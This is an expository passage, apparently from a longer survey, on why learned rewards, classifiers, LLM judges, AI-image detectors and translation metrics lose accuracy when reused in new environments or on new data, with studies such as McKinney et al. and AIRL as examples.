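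Li and colleagues attribute the gap to specialisation. The controllers evolve quickly towards the true one, so later classifiers are mostly tested on a few very similar controllers. A classifier that specialises in those earns a high reward even if it can no longer recognise a robot that drives in a straight line.

The ten-trial rule is harsh, because a classifier that spots a counterfeit in 95 percent of trials would spot it in all ten only about 60 percent of the time, if the trials are independent. But the rule applied to every classifier, so it doesn't explain why selection favoured the worse ones. The 95 percent figure is slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 14,641 controllers to find the best classifier and to score it.

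Anyone who wants to reuse a classifier should therefore choose it by a broad test rather than by its final reward. This is possible even for animals whose rules nobody knows, because a simulator can always generate more fake examples.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

A relearning test checks whether a learned reward can teach the task to a policy it was not trained alongside. Researchers freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and measure how well that policy does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, applied this test to rewards learned from comparisons. They used simulated environments with a known true reward, which they used both to label the comparisons and to evaluate the policies.

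In each round of McKinney and colleagues' procedure, the original policy (the sampler) acts in the environment. The program draws random pairs of short recordings and labels one in each pair as better, usually the one with the higher true reward. The reward network learns from these labels, and the sampler then trains on the updated reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

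With more training, the samplers improved, but new policies trained on the learned rewards got worse. Judging the rewards by their samplers, as most earlier work had done, would have favored the rewards least able to train a new policy.

A gap in the data probably explains this result. With 8 million steps of practice, the sampler soon ran well, so nearly all the recordings showed good running and few showed the stages between bad and good. A new policy starts out moving at random, where such a reward has the least data. With 1 million steps, the recordings covered the whole range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same trend in their small grid environments. Adding comparisons of poor running to the 8-million-step runs would test the hypothesis.

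A related fault appeared in one of those small environments, which had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and rewarded the policy for staying in the inner one. The sampler seldom left the inner room, so the comparisons hardly constrained the learned reward outside it, and the network sometimes gave an outside location a higher reward than any location inside. When McKinney and colleagues computed new policies for these learned rewards, some did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

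They then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. Every new policy now did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers hardly changed.

Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different errors where they have no data. Suppose staying inside earns 1 per step, the true reward outside is 0, and a network's errors at 100 unvisited locations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest error is typically about 1.25, so leaving the room appears worthwhile. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.22 and the largest error to about 0.56, so the policy stays inside. Real networks share a design and much of their data, so their errors overlap and the benefit is smaller.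 McKinney and colleagues also warn that a remedy found in such simple environments may not work at a larger scale.

A faulty reward can still train a good policy in a new setting. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the network learned to predict a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they erased the goal from the picture, the network still predicted a reward close to 1.

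They then placed goals in both corners. Reaching one goal left the other visible, and the network's output for success fell from 1 to about 0. But the output was slightly negative while both goals were visible, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the policy would head for that object instead. A judge's scores can therefore change completely in a new setting without harming the policy trained on them, so it is worth running the relearning test rather than only comparing scores.

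### Separating the goal from the environment

Even an error-free discriminator from adversarial imitation is a poor reward to reuse in a new setting. Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so freezing it at that point makes it useless as a reward, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

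Freezing the discriminator earlier doesn't solve the problem, because its ideal score depends on how often the expert and the policy reach each situation, and that depends on the environment's dynamics (what each action leads to). The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting reward has the training environment's dynamics built into it and fails when they change.

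Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's reward itself, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step, where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. Each potential gained on arriving somewhere cancels on leaving, so the best policy stays the same. The expert's recordings therefore cannot show which potentials, if any, a learned reward contains.

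The potentials matter once the environment changes. Suppose a robot can get round a wall only by the left-hand route. A learned reward might give it 5 points for steering left at the start, because in training that always led to a corridor whose potential was 5 points higher. If someone blocks the route, steering left leaves the robot where it was, but if the reward is computed from the situation and the action, the robot still gets 5 points every time.

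Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the potentials a separate place in the discriminator:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The program calculates π(a|s), the policy's probability of taking action a, and trains the networks g and h. The logit of D is f − log π(a|s), so when D is 0.5 everywhere, f equals log π(a|s) and still distinguishes good actions from bad ones. In the ideal case, h absorbs the potentials and g represents only the goal. After training, the researchers discard h and use g as the reward. Since g receives only the situation, it cannot reward steering left.

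The proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that the true reward depends only on the situation, the expert acts optimally, and the environment is deterministic. It also assumes that a chain of links connects every situation to every other, where two situations are linked if a single earlier situation can lead to either of them in one step.

A piece that moves one square at a time up, down or sideways on a chessboard breaks the last condition. The squares it can reach in one move are always all the same colour, so no link joins the white squares to the black ones. With almost no discounting, the learned reward could be 1 too high on every white square and 1 too low on every black one. These errors cancel as the piece alternates between colours, so its behaviour doesn't reveal them. In a new environment where the piece may stand still, it could collect the extra point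 at every step by staying on a white square. Letting it stand still during training would link the two colours.

In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, Fu and colleagues' method recovered the true reward when the learned reward function, g, received only the state. After the dynamics changed, a new policy trained on g was optimal. When g also received the action, the new policy did only slightly better than random.

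They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A policy trained on g learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, and averaged 130.3 over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward conveyed only part of what the true one did. A policy trained by GAIL on the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the disabled one, but the researchers transferred that policy directly and trained nothing new on GAIL's discriminator, so the score doesn't test relearning. The version of their own method in which g received the action is a closer comparison, and it also failed to make the disabled ant move forward.

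Making g depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On HalfCheetah, the restricted version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one. McKinney and colleagues note that HalfCheetah's true reward depends partly on the action, so the restricted network probably could not represent it.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that later studies often found AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. They blame unstable policy training rather than the method itself. They therefore learn the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's experience, then train the new policy with one that reuses stored experience, and report significantly better transfer.

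Their theoretical argument is less reassuring. They replace the linking condition with one on the rank of a matrix, which in effect requires that the expert not settle into one of several separate regions and stay there. They show that random environments almost always satisfy this condition. But in these environments any situation can lead to any other, while a real robot can reach only nearby situations. The chessboard can also satisfy the rank condition, even though the reward learned on it may not transfer.

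A better-supported approach is to record the expert in more than one environment. If the expert goes left when the left route is open and right when the right route is open, steering left cannot be the goal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough for a reward to transfer to any other dynamics. With a single expert, its guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics.

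Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments in which to request demonstrations. The method first requests demonstrations in every available environment, then requests each new one where it would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so people must still specify in advance what the reward could depend on.

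The evidence for language models comes from a milder kind of reuse. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to score the tokens in a chain of reasoning. The positive examples included the model's own solutions when their answers matched the expert's, and the negative examples included expert solutions with errors added, which discourages the networks from judging by writing style.

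They then used rewards learned with two other language models, on three sets of questions, to pick the best of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. This raised accuracy by 1.9 to 13.0 points over a random pick in all 18 combinations, 12 of which used a reward learned on a different set of questions. But these networks lack AIRL's separate terms for the goal and the potentials, so their success doesn't show that the separation works.

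Picking from 16 finished answers also puts little optimization pressure on a reward. By the formula given earlier for best-of-n selection, it moves the policy a KL divergence of only about 1.8. One of Fanconi and colleagues' results shows that a reward can be good enough to choose between answers and still be a bad one to train on. A policy trained with a reward that scored every token reached 38.4 percent accuracy on school mathematics problems, well below the 70.1 percent that plain fine-tuning achieved. When the same reward was used to pick from 16 of that policy's answers, accuracy rose to 55.7 percent.

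### Judges and detectors on unfamiliar data

A judge can also fail on new data when nobody is training a model against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of senior engineers. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge matched the engineers' ratings exactly 80 percent of the time. With the same instructions, it matched them 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

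The full set of 54 directories probably includes the 15 used for tuning. If so, the judge agreed with the ratings on 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent, which is a larger drop than the overall figure of 28 of 54 suggests. However, only 15 of the 54 had human ratings. Another model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, rated the other 39, so some of the disagreement there may be that model's error rather than the judge's.

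Before any tuning, the judge's agreement on the full set was 46.3 percent. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score limits and added checks left it between 42.6 and 46.3 percent. The only change that clearly helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, which raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. This is one company's experience with a small test, but it suggests that most of the 80 percent came from fitting the 15 examples.

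Detectors of AI-generated images do the same job as a GAN's discriminator, but they have to recognise images from generators that may not have existed when they were trained. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and an equal number of real photographs. They tested 15 detectors with the parameters their developers had released. Accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 55.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Three detectors recognised at most 0.2 percent of the generated images, so they classified almost everything as real.

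Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images and tested them on the rest and on two other collections. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three of these detectors and of the team's own MAFDNet.

| Detector | As released, AIGI-26 | Retrained, AIGI-26 | Retrained, DailyBench | Retrained, Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 52.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| AIDE | 49.7 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
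| LTD | 50.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Retraining worked well on new images from the same 26 generators, so the detectors' designs alone did not cause the earlier failures. Much of the gain disappeared on the other collections, where the detectors now tended to mistake real photographs for generated images. As released, LTD recognised 96.3 percent of real photographs in AIGI-26 but only 3.7 percent of generated images. After retraining, it recognised 94.0 percent of generated images in DailyBench but only 9.9 percent of real photographs. The real photographs in a new collection can therefore differ from a detector's training data as much as the generated images do.

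The file format may partly explain why the released detectors failed. Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors could not use the format as a clue, but the compression may have erased fine traces that older detectors rely on.

Some newer detectors perform better on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tests a detector called FOX on 33 generators. It reports AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a more suspicious score than a random real one, where chance is 50 percent. FOX scored 96.1 on all 33 generators and 93.4 on the 14 released after the dataset used to choose between its saved versions. Four earlier methods, retrained on the same data, scored between 82.5 and 88.8 on those 14. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between real and generated, so a detector can score well on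 it and still misclassify many images. The figures are therefore not comparable with the accuracies in the table, but they show that detectors need not fail on every new generator.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes such failures to gaps in the training examples, much as McKinney and colleagues do for rewards. Its method uses the detector to steer an image generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then adds them to the training data. Across seven benchmarks, this outperformed a recent leading method by 4.6 percent on average. Adding hard examples probably works better than adding more examples like the existing ones, but the method can only add images that the chosen generator can make.

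### What a written formula keeps

Machine translation researchers can compare learned judges with written formulas on the same unfamiliar texts. The simplest formulas count the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. Learned metrics start from a pretrained language network, which developers often fine-tune on people's ratings of translations. The fine-tuned metrics had performed best in the field's annual evaluations, and the organisers also described them as robust across subjects.

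*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested metrics on biomedical texts. Metrics fine-tuned on human ratings lost substantially more of their agreement with human judgements than word-overlap formulas or pretrained metrics without this fine-tuning. Since the pretrained metrics are also neural networks, the weakness seems to come from fine-tuning on a narrow range of ratings rather than from using a network. Even after the larger drop, a fine-tuned metric can still agree with human judgements better than a formula does.

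A word-overlap formula is computed the same way for a medical abstract as for a news story, but how well it measures translation quality can change. If medical texts have one accepted translation for most terms, a missing word is a good sign of an error, but it may not indicate one in a text that allows many good wordings.

In the swarm experiments, squared error would have been valid only with the robots' sensor readings. The true reward stayed valid for the disabled ant because moving forward was still the goal.

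A frozen network computes the same function in every setting, just as a formula does. The advantage of a formula, as with PESQ, is that people can find its errors by reading it. When nobody can work out its errors in advance, as with word overlap, a formula needs to be checked against new human ratings in the new setting, just like a fine-tuned metric.
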